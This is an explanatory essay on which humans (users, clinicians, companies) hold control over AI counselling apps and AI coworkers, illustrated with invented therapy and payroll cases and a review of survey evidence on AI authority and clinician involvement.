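# Whether people want humans to keep control when AI acts as a therapist or coworker

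## What does it mean for humans to keep control over an AI therapist or coworker?

Software built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now does part of the work of counsellors and office colleagues. People talk to it about low moods, and companies use it to handle invoices, program code and pay records. Human control over such a system means that a person can know what it is doing, permit or refuse its next step, stop it, override its decision, or bring in someone else. That person may be the user, a qualified professional supervising the system, or someone at the company that built or bought it. Their interests can conflict, so a rule that "humans stay in control" is unclear unless it specifies which humans.

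### The two roles

An AI mental health provider is an AI system that gives psychological support or therapy. Some developers build systems specifically for this, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, convened an advisory committee on them in November 2025. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) covers products that their makers intend to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition, including therapist-like chatbots that work with or without a health care provider's oversight. The committee's main example was a hypothetical prescription app for adults with major depression who were not in therapy.

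Other people use a general chatbot as a counsellor, although its maker built it for information and everyday tasks. The committee's chair left these chatbots out of the discussion, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Wellness apps fall between general chatbots and treatments. The Jed Foundation's *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support* explains that these apps offer help with stress or emotional well-being but make no medical claims, so the rules for treatments don't apply to them.

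Unlike a prescription app, a general chatbot has no prescriber. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the human oversight it needs depends on its role. If the chatbot is therapy, a licensed clinician is responsible for prescribing it, monitoring whether it works and dealing with harm. Without the clinician, it resembles an over-the-counter medicine. If it is more like a friend, it might need much less oversight, though worries about safety remain. It is hard to settle on one level of oversight because the same chatbot can be a friend and a therapist in one night, with no change in the software.

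Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, show how much our judgement of a chatbot's behaviour depends on its role. In their example, a user tells a chatbot that she is lonely and depressed, and it declines to discuss her personal life. This reply seems like a fault if the chatbot is a mental health screening tool, but a sensible limit if it is a maths tutor. Earp and colleagues call the expectations behind such judgements relational norms, which are shared ideas of how each party in a given kind of relationship should behave.

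An AI agent plans and takes actions with software tools on someone's behalf, such as fetching a document, filling in a form or pressing a button on a website. An AI coworker is an AI agent that carries out multi-step work alongside people and that the team treats as one of its members. People give instructions to an AI coworker, whereas an AI manager allocates shifts, rates performance or tells people what to do next. For people under an AI manager, control mostly means being able to contest decisions about them.

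### Who holds control, and over what

User control means the person using the AI can make decisions, refuse, and stop or redirect the AI. Professional oversight is review or supervision by a qualified person, such as a clinician or a responsible manager. Organisational control means the AI company, clinic or employer can set what the AI may do and monitor its use.

Organisational control is the easiest to overlook, because the organisation does not appear in the conversation. Earp and colleagues call relationships with AI "layered" for this reason. The provider typically decides which kinds of interaction are possible and whether the AI sounds friendly or professional, and it can raise the price, alter the system or switch it off. Some users of Replika, a companion app, reported real harm after its makers updated it to stop returning sexual advances. A user can avoid most of the provider's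 control by running an openly available model on her own computer, which gives her full operational control, but then nobody else would be able to notice if she were in danger.

The powers themselves come apart too. A person may have the power to

- be informed of what the AI has done or noticed,
- approve an action before it happens,
- stop the AI,
- override its decision with another one, or
- switch to a person, which designers call escalation.

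ChatGPT's trusted contact feature divides control between the user, who chooses whom the company may alert, and the company's reviewers, who decide whether to send the alert. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, the user nominates one adult, who must accept within a week. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that the company may notify the contact, and a small team of trained people reviews the situation. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a brief notification but no transcript, as Tech Edition's *ChatGPT introduces a trusted contact feature for users at risk of self-harm* reports.

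For AI coworkers, *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) distinguishes the authority to execute a task, break it into parts, start it, and change the terms of the collaboration. A manager who approves every action may feel in charge even though the agent decides which actions she is asked to approve.

The final say is the right to settle disagreements between the human and the AI. A person can have this right but almost never use it.

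### Control is neither trust nor autonomy

Trust is a willingness to rely on something, while control is power over it. An airline passenger trusts the pilot but has no control over the flight, and a manager may hold a veto over software she does not trust. Trust affects how people use their control, since someone who trusts a system may stop checking it and approve whatever it proposes.

Autonomy has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In ethics, it is a person's ability to govern her own life. For machines, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They argue that developers choose this level and that it does not simply rise with ability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. An agent can also have high autonomy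 with few capabilities, for example if it can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised.

Their scale has five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. (The Human Agency Scale, which also has five levels, starts from how much human involvement a work task needs.) The scale works well for the relationship between an agent and whoever asked for its services, but in therapy it can miss a clinician's control. If a clinician had to approve each reply that an app sent to a patient, most people would say the app had very little autonomy. But the patient is the user, and her involvement would not have increased.

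### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers were ranking the division of work between people and machines long before chatbots. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea equipment, and on to the levels of driving automation that the car industry uses. The common vocabulary today is coarser:

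- Human in the loop: the AI cannot act until a person approves.
- Human on the loop: the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can step in.
- Human out of the loop: the AI acts with nobody placed to step in.

Prove AI's *Four arrangements, one name*, an essay from a software vendor, takes much the same distinction from a 2026 survey of financial firms and complains that documents often use "human in the loop" without specifying the arrangement. The criticism is fair, because Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* applies the phrase to humans who give guidance, correct errors or make final decisions, and an error may be corrected well after it has done damage. It is more useful to limit the phrase to approval before an act, since correction afterward protects people from different things.

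Keeping a human in the loop in the narrow sense is demanding in talking therapy, because a clinician would have to approve every message before the patient saw it. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team tested a therapy chatbot called Therabot under human monitoring, says in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume that a human should stay in the loop for now. But the oversight he describes is mostly on the loop, since it consists of reviewing interactions, intervening in crises and correcting the AI's errors.

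Humans can also keep control at more than one level. In the same volume, the law professor Hank Greely would accept AI care with no human directly involved in its use, given good enough proof that it works, but he insists that humans decide whether and how society uses AI at all. The public can therefore control the technology even if no human oversees individual conversations. A human who is formally in the loop, however, may have little power in practice. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) points out that these arrangements involve many technical design decisions and can fail for reasons outside the human's control.

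### Four levels of automation in psychotherapy

*A Framework for Automation in Psychotherapy* (Zac Imel, Brent Kious, Vivek Srikumar and three colleagues, *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, 2026) is the best available guide to what control means in the counselling role. It argues that talk of replacing therapists hides more modest uses, and that one has to know exactly what a system automates before judging it. The framework has four categories.

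In **Category A, the scripted chatbot**, humans write all the content in advance. The patient picks from fixed answers or types freely, and an algorithm selects the next prepared response.

In **Category B**, a human conducts the therapy and an AI evaluates the therapist. The AI summarises and rates the sessions and gives the therapist feedback, sometimes during the session.

In **Category C**, AI assists a therapist by suggesting a phrase, a question or an intervention, such as showing more empathy. The therapist decides what to do with the suggestion and delivers the care.

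**Category D, AI that treats the patient directly.** The AI generates its own responses, and no human has written them beforehand.

Human control does not necessarily shrink with each step from one category to the next. A scripted chatbot may run at three in the morning with no clinician awake, but its writers chose every sentence it can produce. In Category B, the therapist still runs the session, but the AI observes and rates her, and a clinic can use the ratings for quality control. Her patient still has a human therapist, but an unseen AI is now listening too. Srikumar says in the University of Utah's *How far can automation and AI support psychotherapy?* that questions about who consents and who is responsible for mistakes arise at every level, but their importance changes.

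Category D is the loosest of the four. In the University of Utah account, the AI treats patients "possibly with supervision", whereas *The Therabot Is In*, a teaching column from the Association for Psychological Science, describes human oversight as still present to varying degrees. An app with a clinician on call and an app with no human oversight both seem to fit. A patient who knows that an app is in Category D therefore knows that AI writes the replies, but not whether anyone supervises it. According to the Utah account, users and even health systems often cannot tell which kind of technology they have.

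Imel co-founded Lyssn, which develops AI programs to improve the quality of behavioural health services. These programs are close to Category B. Srikumar asks why anyone would deploy the riskiest version when lighter ones are ready. That argument happens to favour products like Lyssn's, but the classification does not depend on it.

Other schemes classify systems by ability. *AI Agents Are Coming* describes five stages, from systems that do well on fixed tests of knowledge to systems technically capable of conducting therapy alone. These stages forecast what could work but don't settle who has control, since a clinic could still require a system at the top stage to get a clinician's approval before acting.

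### A conversation at night

In an invented case, a woman with depression talks most nights to an AI counselling app, which belongs in Category D. She has told it things she has told nobody else. One night the app's software flags several of her messages as possible signs of suicide risk. The app could continue the conversation, show her a crisis line, alert a clinician or alert the emergency services.

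The person using an AI therapist could hold control herself. The app might ask her before contacting anyone and give her a button that connects her to a person. The FDA committee discussed a "single tap" button like this, along with a plan for worsening symptoms that patient and clinician agree on in advance. A clinician could instead hold control by receiving the alert, reading the conversation and taking over. The company could also hold control, since it sets the threshold at which messages count as a warning, decides whether staff are on duty to review them, and can later change both. Law and professional codes may limit each of these choices.

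Letting a clinician read a patient's conversations with an AI therapist complicates human control, because it increases professional oversight while reducing the patient's own control. In ordinary therapy, she chooses what her therapist hears. Once a clinician can open the transcript, she loses that choice over everything she has typed, including whatever she wrote when she thought the app was private. She may also lose some control over what happens next, because the clinician can act on the messages against her wishes. Her control is reduced even if the clinician saves her life and she is later glad of it.

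Designers can soften the trade-off between a patient's control and her clinician's knowledge. The committee wanted the prescriber to receive information about a patient's use of the device. That could mean only how often she opens the app and her symptom scores, not what she wrote. The app could send alerts without transcripts. It could also ask for her consent on the first day, when she is well enough to think about it. Each of these options gives her back some control but leaves the clinician knowing less in a crisis.

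### A correction to the payroll

In a second invented case, a payroll officer at a company asks the payroll team's AI coworker to check last month's figures. It finds that sixty employees did not get their night-shift supplement. It works out what the company owes them, prepares the corrected payments and is ready to send them.

The officer is the user. The head of payroll, who is responsible for the figures, has professional oversight. The employer has organisational control because it limits payments and keeps records of the agent's activity. The vendor also has organisational control because it can change the agent. The sixty employees have the most obvious interest in the outcome but none of these powers.

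The five roles that Feng and colleagues describe show how differently the same agent could work with the officer.

| The officer's role | What the agent does | What the officer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request while she plans the correction | Direct every step |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the checking with her | Edit its work or take over at any time |
| Consultant | Leads the work and asks her about pay rules | Pause it and ask for changes, perhaps not take over |
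| Approver | Prepares everything and asks her to sign off | Accept or reject the payments |
| Observer | Sends the payments and keeps a log | Read the log or use an emergency off-switch |

The officer is in the loop for the payment itself as an approver, but barely on the loop as an observer, because an off-switch she reaches after the transfer can't stop it. If the agent has misread the pay rules, overriding it the next morning is much less useful than refusing the night before, since money is awkward to recover from sixty bank accounts. Approval has a weakness too, because the officer may have to list beforehand which actions need her consent. Feng and colleagues treat it as an open problem how an agent can reliably recognise the consequential ones she left out.

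Control moves between people here too. If the employer requires the head of payroll to sign off every correction, the officer loses the final say to the head of payroll, not to the AI. She also loses some privacy, because the company's record of what the agent did will show what she asked it to do and when. But that record is about the company's money and her working day, whereas the woman's therapy transcript is about her own life.

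## Do people accept an AI's authority in roles where they accept a person's?

A payroll officer will usually hold back a payment if the head of payroll tells her to, because giving that instruction is part of the head's job. If an AI coworker gave her the same instruction for the same good reason, she might agree with it and still not think she had to obey. Authority here means a right to direct someone or to decide on their behalf, and a person can be clever or powerful without having it. The evidence on AI and authority is thin and mostly American, but fairly clear. People say a human should have at least as much authority as an AI, even when the AI does a job that would normally put a person in charge. They are more willing to accept an AI's advice than its authority, though some studies suggest they would prefer the facts without a recommendation.

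### The Relational Norms model

Earp and colleagues use the Relational Norms model, a theory from moral psychology, to explain what people expect of each other. People who interact repeatedly keep facing the same few coordination problems, and societies develop rules that solve them. The model sorts these rules into four "cooperative functions".

| Function | What the rules achieve | A relationship where people expect it |
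|---|---|---|
| Care | One person meets another's needs without expecting repayment | Parent and child |
| Transaction | Both sides gain from a fair exchange and keep track of who owes what | Customer and seller |
| Hierarchy | People with unequal authority work together to the benefit of both | Boss and employee |
| Mating | People find and keep a sexual or romantic partner | Long-term romantic partners |

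Most relationships serve several functions, and people can believe that a relationship should not serve a particular one. Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025), in *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, give siblings as an example. In an earlier survey, a representative sample of Americans wanted strong care between siblings, little transaction or hierarchy, and no mating. They expected less care but more transaction and hierarchy between a boss and an employee.

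Researchers tested the model by measuring these profiles in one group of people and using them to predict how another group would judge particular acts. People thought refusing a reasonable order, for instance, was worse between boss and employee than in less hierarchical relationships. The profiles predicted such judgements better than genetic relatedness, social closeness or interdependence did. However, this work covered only relationships between humans, and the model describes the norms people hold, not whether those norms are good.

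Of the functions a relationship can serve, hierarchy matters most for control, and it can accompany any of the others. Care, for example, comes with hierarchy between a parent and a young child but not between close friends. People would expect exchange between coworkers of the same rank, with little hierarchy.

A therapist is harder to classify because she attends to her patient's needs, which looks like care, but does it for a fee. Earp and colleagues separate caring *about* someone from caring *behaviour*, which a person can also provide under a contract. A nurse may come to care about some of her patients, but she washes and feeds them because it is her job, and she would probably stop if nobody paid her. Earp and colleagues think an AI nurse or therapist may be less problematic than an AI friend, because patients of human professionals also know they are paying for a service. This partly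 answers the complaint that an AI therapist doesn't really care, but not the question of whether a patient should follow its instructions.

### Can an AI have authority over a person?

Authority usually has limits. In one of Earp and colleagues' examples, a military commander can give a soldier orders on the battlefield but can't tell her how many video games to play off duty. Within such limits, they argue, unequal authority benefits both sides only if four conditions hold:

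1. Both partners have a stake in how things turn out.
2. Each partner suits the role, whether superior or subordinate.
3. The subordinate carries out reasonable and ethical instructions competently, without needless delay and with due respect.
4. The superior earns trust by leading well, which includes taking responsibility, using sound judgement and making good use of what the subordinate contributes.

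A theatre director and an actor, for example, both want the play to succeed. The actor may follow the director's odd idea for a difficult scene out of trust, and the director should leave her room to improvise.

An AI has trouble meeting the first condition. Earp and colleagues assume that current systems have no welfare, so nothing can go well or badly for them. A developer can give an AI supervisor goals, such as high productivity and contented staff, but those goals reflect what the employer wants. A worker who follows the AI supervisor is therefore serving the employer's stake. Earp and colleagues also warn that the person operating an AI system may take an unfair share of the blame when it fails, while the company that provides it keeps more influence than it admits.

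Whether an AI meets the second condition depends on the job, because it might have the abilities that one leadership role requires and lack those needed for another.

AI does well on the third condition in some ways, because it works fast, doesn't tire and stays polite. But people also expect a good subordinate to refuse an order that is illegal or plainly wrong, and to answer for what she does. If a manager told a payroll clerk to falsify the figures, her colleagues would expect her to refuse. Developers can program an AI to refuse such requests, and Earp and colleagues think they should. These refusals typically restrict users but not the developers, who can change the rules, and users can often get round them too.

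The fourth condition raises the philosophical problem. If authority requires the capacity for moral responsibility, and AI systems lack that capacity, then an AI can act as if it is in charge but can never really be in charge. Earp and colleagues compare it to a small child who gives orders to her older siblings, who may play along but have no duty to obey. They do not claim to have settled whether this argument works.

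It seems that an AI could have authority without moral responsibility, because authority can be borrowed. A traffic light has no moral responsibility, but drivers ought to stop at it because a public body with authority over the road put it there. An AI manager could pass on an employer's authority in much the same way, and the worker's duty would be to the employer. This applies much less to therapy, because outside compulsory treatment a clinic has no right to command an adult patient and so can't lend that right to an app. A therapist's authority comes mostly from her expertise and the patient's willingness to be guided, so an AI therapist would need to gain authority that way or do without it. An AI coworker of equal rank has no authority over its colleagues unless the employer gives it some.

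Earp and colleagues see reasons why people might or might not treat an AI as having authority. People may be afraid to hand over important decisions entirely. They may also feel that a machine isn't the kind of thing one obeys, since they are used to technology that serves them. On the other hand, people tend to defer to whoever keeps being right. If an AI is consistently competent, its users may start to follow its recommendations routinely, which would give it informal authority.

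An AI teacher might explain things well, notice confusion, and respond kindly to a student who has lost confidence. When it tells the class to stop talking and hand in their homework, the students and their parents may come to feel that the students really ought to obey. An AI therapist could gain the same authority over months of good advice, without a clinic or regulator deciding that it should.

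### A survey on seven relationships

The most direct evidence on what people think comes from a survey that covers both roles. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues asked 432 US adults, a sample nationally representative by gender, about seven relationships: fellow workers, supervisor and assistant, teacher and student, mental health provider and patient, customer and seller, long-term romantic partners, and close friends. Participants imagined a world ten years in the future with AI agents. Depending on the condition, the researchers described each relationship as one between two humans or between a human and a superintelligent AI. Participants then rated how far each party should, or should not, behave in line with care, hierarchy, transaction and mating.

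In nearly all the relationships studied, people wanted the human to have at least as much authority as the AI. This held both in relationships between equals and in those where the human had the traditionally subordinate role. For example, they thought a human student should have authority equal to an AI teacher's. The researchers had expected some resistance, suggesting in their research plan that people might object to being under an AI or reject such arrangements altogether.

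In their other answers, participants resisted care and mating with an AI more than with a human, most obviously in romantic relationships and close friendships. But they didn't reject AI in every respect. Their answers for AI and humans didn't differ on any one norm across all seven relationships, or on all four norms within any one relationship.

The researchers compared the ratings using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose 100 people rate how far a human therapist should direct her patient, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much), and another 100 rate the same thing for an AI therapist. Each group's cumulative distribution shows, for each point on the scale, how many people chose that rating or a lower one.

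| Rating | Human therapist: people at or below it | AI therapist: people at or below it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 45 | 30 |
| 3 | 35 | 70 | 35 |
| 4 | 70 | 90 | 20 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The largest gap is 35 people in 100, so the statistic, D, is 0.35. The formula is D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|, where F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of each group that gave a rating of x or lower. D is 0 if the two groups answered identically and 1 if every rating in one group is lower than every rating in the other.

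This statistic can detect differences between groups even when their averages are the same. If half of one group chose 1 and half chose 5, while everyone in the other group chose 3, both averages would be 3 but D would be 0.5. But D does not show the direction of a difference. If people had wanted the AI therapist to direct patients *more* than the human one, D could still have been 0.35.

Reinecke and colleagues give two D values, both for cases where people answered similarly about humans and AI. For mating between teacher and student, D was 0.08, because participants thought romance was wrong whether or not the teacher was an AI. For transaction between romantic partners, it was 0.15. The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the groups really had the same views, was 1.00 in both cases after a Bonferroni correction. The correction multiplies each p-value by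 the number of comparisons, up to a maximum of 1, because many comparisons will produce some gaps by chance. Chance could easily explain gaps of this size, though this doesn't prove that people apply identical norms to humans and AI.

Reinecke and her co-authors published the survey as a three-page, peer-reviewed paper in the proceedings of a 2025 convention. They describe the authority result only in words, without a score for any role, and don't identify the exception or exceptions behind "nearly all". So readers can't tell whether people insist on human authority more strongly with an AI therapist or an AI coworker.

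The result probably means something different in each role, though. Two human colleagues of the same rank already have roughly equal authority, so if people want a worker to have at least as much authority as her AI colleague, some may be treating the AI as an ordinary equal and others may be putting it below her. Equality would be a bigger change in therapy, because patients usually come for guidance, but a smaller change than in a classroom, because a therapist can't discipline patients and they can leave.

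The result also doesn't show that people want a clinician to supervise the AI, because participants compared the authority of only the patient and the AI. Professional oversight and user control both give a human authority over the AI, but they can conflict, as they do in the night-time conversation. This survey can't distinguish people who want one from people who want the other.

Participants also had to imagine a superintelligence, which may have affected their answers. In their research plan, Reinecke and colleagues define this as a system that consistently and significantly exceeds human performance, acts autonomously and sets its own goals. They point out that the idea brings up common worries about AI replacing or even exterminating humans. Participants with those worries may have insisted on human authority more than they would with an ordinary counselling app. But others could have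 been more willing to defer, because an AI that knows more than any human has a better claim to deference than a chatbot that makes basic mistakes.

Participants didn't grant a superintelligent teacher authority over a student, as they should have if they cared only about competence. This is some evidence against the idea that AI will gain authority just by getting better, but it isn't strong, because the informal authority that Earp and colleagues predict grows out of experience, and nobody has experience of a superintelligent therapist. Someone can also believe that she and the AI are equals and still do what it suggests every time. For this sort of reason, the research plan recommends measuring behaviour as well as opinions, and it cites evidence that people may act as though AI systems have desires while denying that the systems have any.

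### Taking advice from an AI

Advice binds people less than authority does, because they can ignore it. Even so, people seem to want different advice from an AI than from a human. In *Autonomy or Guidance: What Users Want from AI versus Human Advisors*, Wiesenfeld and Nov gave people a health scenario and a finance scenario, and compared four adviser designs. Two of them, "outcome efficacy" and "outcome expectancy", came from the side of the moral debate that puts results first. In the other two, the adviser either gives only information ("complete agency") or adds a recommendation ("guided agency").

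Participants rejected designs that restricted their autonomy, whether the adviser was a human or an AI. They preferred to get information with a recommendation from a human expert, but information alone from an AI. Wiesenfeld and Nov conclude that people assign different normative roles to AI and to human experts. On this view, an AI counsellor acts within its role when it lists three ways of handling a panic attack, but may be overstepping if it tells the user which to choose, even though people would accept this from a human counsellor.

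The part of this finding about human authority agrees with older research. Samantha Kassirer, Emma Levine and Celia Gaertig studied how people judge advisers who leave a hard decision entirely to them. Their six experiments with 3,867 participants, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, suggest that patients prefer guidance from experts (Medical Xpress, *New research suggests patients prefer expert guidance for medical decisions*, 2020).

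In one experiment, participants imagined that they had to choose between two medical procedures and asked their doctor what to do. The doctor explained that the risks differed and that either procedure could turn out well, then either told the patient which one to choose, which the researchers call paternalism, or left the choice to the patient without recommending either. According to ConsultantLive, participants rated the doctor who made a recommendation as more competent and more helpful, and were more willing to return to that doctor or recommend them to others. HCPLive describes a further experiment in which people preferred the doctor who made a recommendation, whether or not the patient had asked for one.

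The same preference appeared outside medicine and remained when both kinds of adviser offered expert guidance. Advisers didn't expect this preference. So a human therapist who refuses on principle to say what she would do may be respecting her patient's autonomy in a way the patient finds unhelpful.

"Paternalism" is a strong word for what happened in the first experiment, because the doctor recommended a procedure that the patient could still refuse. These results don't show that people want an expert to overrule them, and they fit well enough with Wiesenfeld and Nov's finding that people reject restrictions on their autonomy from human experts too. People apparently like a human expert to give an opinion, as long as the decision remains their own.

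People may want less of an opinion from an AI because they think recommending is a human's job, or because they doubt that the AI is good enough. The blog post *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI* favours the second explanation, that people judge the reliability of the two advisers differently. Doubts about reliability should fade as AI improves, but a belief about its proper role might not. In experiments that MIT Sloan describes, most people preferred a human adviser when the AI was equally competent, but preferred the AI when researchers portrayed it as more competent. That supports the reliability explanation for advice, though the superintelligence survey suggests that competence isn't enough for authority.

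The gap may also depend on how human the AI seems. Wiesenfeld and Nov, quoted in the blog post, cite research in which people were significantly more likely to follow advice from a human, such as a romantic partner, than from an AI. The difference nearly disappeared when the AI had humanlike features. Gaining informal authority this way is less reassuring than the way Earp and colleagues describe, because a company can give a counselling app a name and a warm manner without improving its advice.

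### Advising and acting

Two experiments from 2026 are relevant to the same preference, though neither repeats the survey of seven relationships. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) offered people three kinds of AI help in a negotiation: an adviser, a coach, and a delegate that took over more of the control. Asked which they preferred, 107 participants (44%) chose the adviser, 47 the delegate and 37 the coach, although the delegate produced the highest welfare for the negotiators.

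A wish for control seems to explain this choice only in part. Some participants said they distrusted AI and were confident in their own decisions, but participants also mentioned ease of use and effectiveness. The coach was also meant to leave people more control than the delegate, yet it was no more popular. Perhaps an adviser appeals to people because it does some of the thinking but leaves the decision to them.

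The adviser's popularity doesn't necessarily contradict Wiesenfeld and Nov's finding that people want only information from AI, because the studies offered different alternatives. People who chose an adviser over a coach or a delegate might still have accepted plain information. Across the studies, people were least keen on options that took decisions away from them, although the coach was also unpopular and doesn't fit this pattern.

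*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of letting an AI act rather than only advise. Participants saw several AI advisers' answers, then could choose advisers for new tasks or opt out of using any. They were significantly more likely to opt out when the AI would carry out an action for them than when it would only advise on the same task. This resembles the difference between the payroll officer asking her AI coworker what it would do about the missing supplements and letting it send the money.

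The same experiment suggests that people judge an AI's reasons when they can see them. While participants were reading the advisers' answers, they chose one that shared their reasons 10.1% more often than one that matched only their decision. When they chose advisers for new tasks without seeing the answers, that lead shrank by 9.7 percentage points, leaving very little of it. People seem to grant an AI some standing when its reasons are good, but they shift back towards whichever adviser reaches the right decision when they can't see its answers.

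All of these results rest on hypothetical choices, which may not match what people do in practice. Wiesenfeld and Nov note that many people use AI agents that make decisions for them, despite the overwhelming preference in their study for designs that protect the user's agency. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) treats this as a trade, in which people give up some control over a decision to get a better outcome. In its three experiments, 841 participants weighed algorithms against human decision-makers in money and romance. If people are willing to trade away control, their answers about who should be in charge are initial preferences, which the benefits on offer may change considerably.

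### Cultural differences

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, surveyed European Americans, African Americans and Chinese people about the AI they would ideally like to have in the future. Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI than European Americans did, and more important to feel connected with it. African Americans' answers had something in common with those of both other groups.

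Ge and colleagues attribute these differences to two models of the self. In the independent model, common among European Americans, a person sees herself as separate from her surroundings and acts on them to suit her own goals. She sees the environment as background, and good technology as part of that background. In the interdependent model, more common in China, a person sees herself as connected to other people and her surroundings, and adjusts to them, so an AI that takes an active part in her life is less of an intrusion. African Americans tend to draw on both models, so the researchers predicted that their preferences would fall between those of the other two groups.

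As expected, a pilot study found that Chinese respondents were more likely than either American group to want the environment to influence what people do. In the main study, European Americans preferred an AI with few ways of influencing people. They wanted it to have little autonomy or spontaneity, to have no emotions, and to remain abstract. They were happy for it to provide care but did not want it to need any. Chinese respondents were more open to an AI that could influence them.

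This is a problem for any claim about what "people" want that rests on American samples. But it doesn't show that Chinese users would accept an AI therapist's authority. People can want less control than another group does and still want quite a lot of it. They can also feel close to an AI and let it affect them without thinking they have to obey it, as most people do with their friends. Ge and colleagues call their surveys exploratory and stress that each group varies a lot, with people in some regions of China more independent than those in others. They asked about ideal AI in general, so nobody yet knows whether the same differences would appear for a counsellor or a colleague.

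Norms also change within a single culture. In the research plan, Reinecke and colleagues point to medicine, where over the past century doctors went from making decisions with little input from patients to sharing those decisions with them. They expect views about AI to change as people get used to it, and roles that now seem far-fetched or frightening, such as an AI employer, may come to seem more plausible. They also suggest that people who are used to treating AI teachers as equals might begin to expect the same from human teachers. Only surveys that repeat the same questions over several years could show whether either shift is happening.

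## Do people want a clinician involved when AI gives mental health support?

Most people want a clinician involved, and they tend to want this more strongly when the stakes are higher. Many will let an AI explain a problem or flag it for someone else to review. Far fewer would accept an AI in place of a therapist, and very few want it to decide alone what happens when someone may be suicidal. This pattern comes from comparing different surveys, none of which asked the same people about every task.

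"Involved" is also vague. A patient who sees a therapist on Tuesdays and talks to an app on other nights has a clinician involved in her care, but that clinician may not know what the app tells her.

### National polls

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that 46% of US adults in June 2025 thought AI should play at least a small role in providing mental health support. Two months later, only 11% told the polling company YouGov that they were open to using AI tools for mental health. The gap probably reflects the different questions more than a change in opinion. Pew asked about people in general and offered "a small role" as an answer, which could mean anything from suggesting a breathing exercise to taking notes for a therapist. YouGov asked respondents about using the tools themselves.

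The results change again when the question mentions a human. In spring 2026, 66% of Americans were uncomfortable with the idea of an AI therapist instead of an in-person visit, according to YouGov's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems*.

The most direct question about clinicians comes from an older survey, conducted in December 2022. Pew Research Center's *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (2023) reports that 46% of respondents said only people who are also seeing a therapist should use mental health chatbots. Another 28% thought these chatbots should not be available at all. So nearly three-quarters wanted either a therapist alongside the chatbot or no chatbot. But the survey began twelve days after ChatGPT's release, so few respondents could have known what a modern chatbot is like.

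In Pew's newest poll, most Americans who took a side thought chatbots did more harm than good (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). Pew did not ask whether a clinician should be involved.

| Poll | Sample and dates | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,023 US adults, 9–15 June 2025 | What role AI should play in providing mental health support to people | Big 11%, small 34%, none 36% |
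| YouGov | 1,502 US adults, August 2025 | Whether they are open to using AI-powered tools for mental health | Open 11%, reluctant 49% |
| YouGov | About 1,100 US adult citizens, spring 2026 | How comfortable they would be with an AI therapist rather than an in-person visit, if they were seeking therapy | Comfortable 23%, uncomfortable 66% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | 3,488 US adults, 22–28 June 2026 | Whether chatbots do more to hurt or help people who use them for support with depression | Hurt 36%, help 17%, not sure 33% |
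| Pew Research Center | 11,004 US adults, 12–18 December 2022 | Who should be able to use mental health chatbots | Only people also seeing a therapist 46%, nobody 28%, anyone 23% |

Pew recruits its panel by random sampling, whereas YouGov's respondents signed up to take surveys, so Pew's figures deserve somewhat more weight.

### Information and self-help

People are least worried about AI when the problem is an everyday one, such as stress. For stress, Kikuchi and colleagues found that 29% of Americans thought chatbots did more to hurt people and 22% thought they did more to help. The gap was much wider for depression (36% against 17%) and loneliness (39% against 19%).

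The seriousness of a problem can't fully explain people's pessimism, because they were at least as pessimistic about loneliness, which is not an illness, as about depression. Perhaps they think lonely people need company and that a chatbot keeps them from looking for it. Around three in ten were unsure about each problem, so opinion is still forming.

People who use chatbots for support are more positive about using them for loneliness. Purohit and Heuer (2026), in *A Conditional Companion*, interviewed 20 people in the UK who live with mental health conditions and had used large language models for support. The participants found the chatbots useful for everyday worries, intrusive thoughts and loneliness, but inadequate for trauma, suicidal thoughts and complicated social situations. They liked that the chatbots didn't judge them and let them set the pace of the conversation. For some of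 these uses, having no clinician present may be part of the appeal.

All 20 people had already chosen to use a chatbot, so they probably think better of chatbots than most patients do. That makes the limits they set more persuasive, since they were familiar with the technology.

Polls about "AI therapists" also miss much of this low-level support, because people don't call it therapy. In YouGov's 2026 surveys, 6% of Americans said they had used AI for therapy, but 25% had used it for advice on a personal matter. KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, found that 16% had used it for mental health information or advice in the past year. Someone who rejects an AI therapist in a survey may still ask a chatbot how to stop worrying about her job.

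### Screening

Patients seem relaxed about AI being used to screen for possible problems, perhaps because a human normally takes over afterwards. In *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, one interviewee was happy for an AI to sort patients into categories before a doctor came in, because it would save time. Lee, Wright and colleagues (2025) interviewed 29 adults with anxiety for *Artificial intelligence conversational agents in mental health*. Some who doubted that AI could provide therapy accepted it for initial screenings and for matching patients with a suitable professional.

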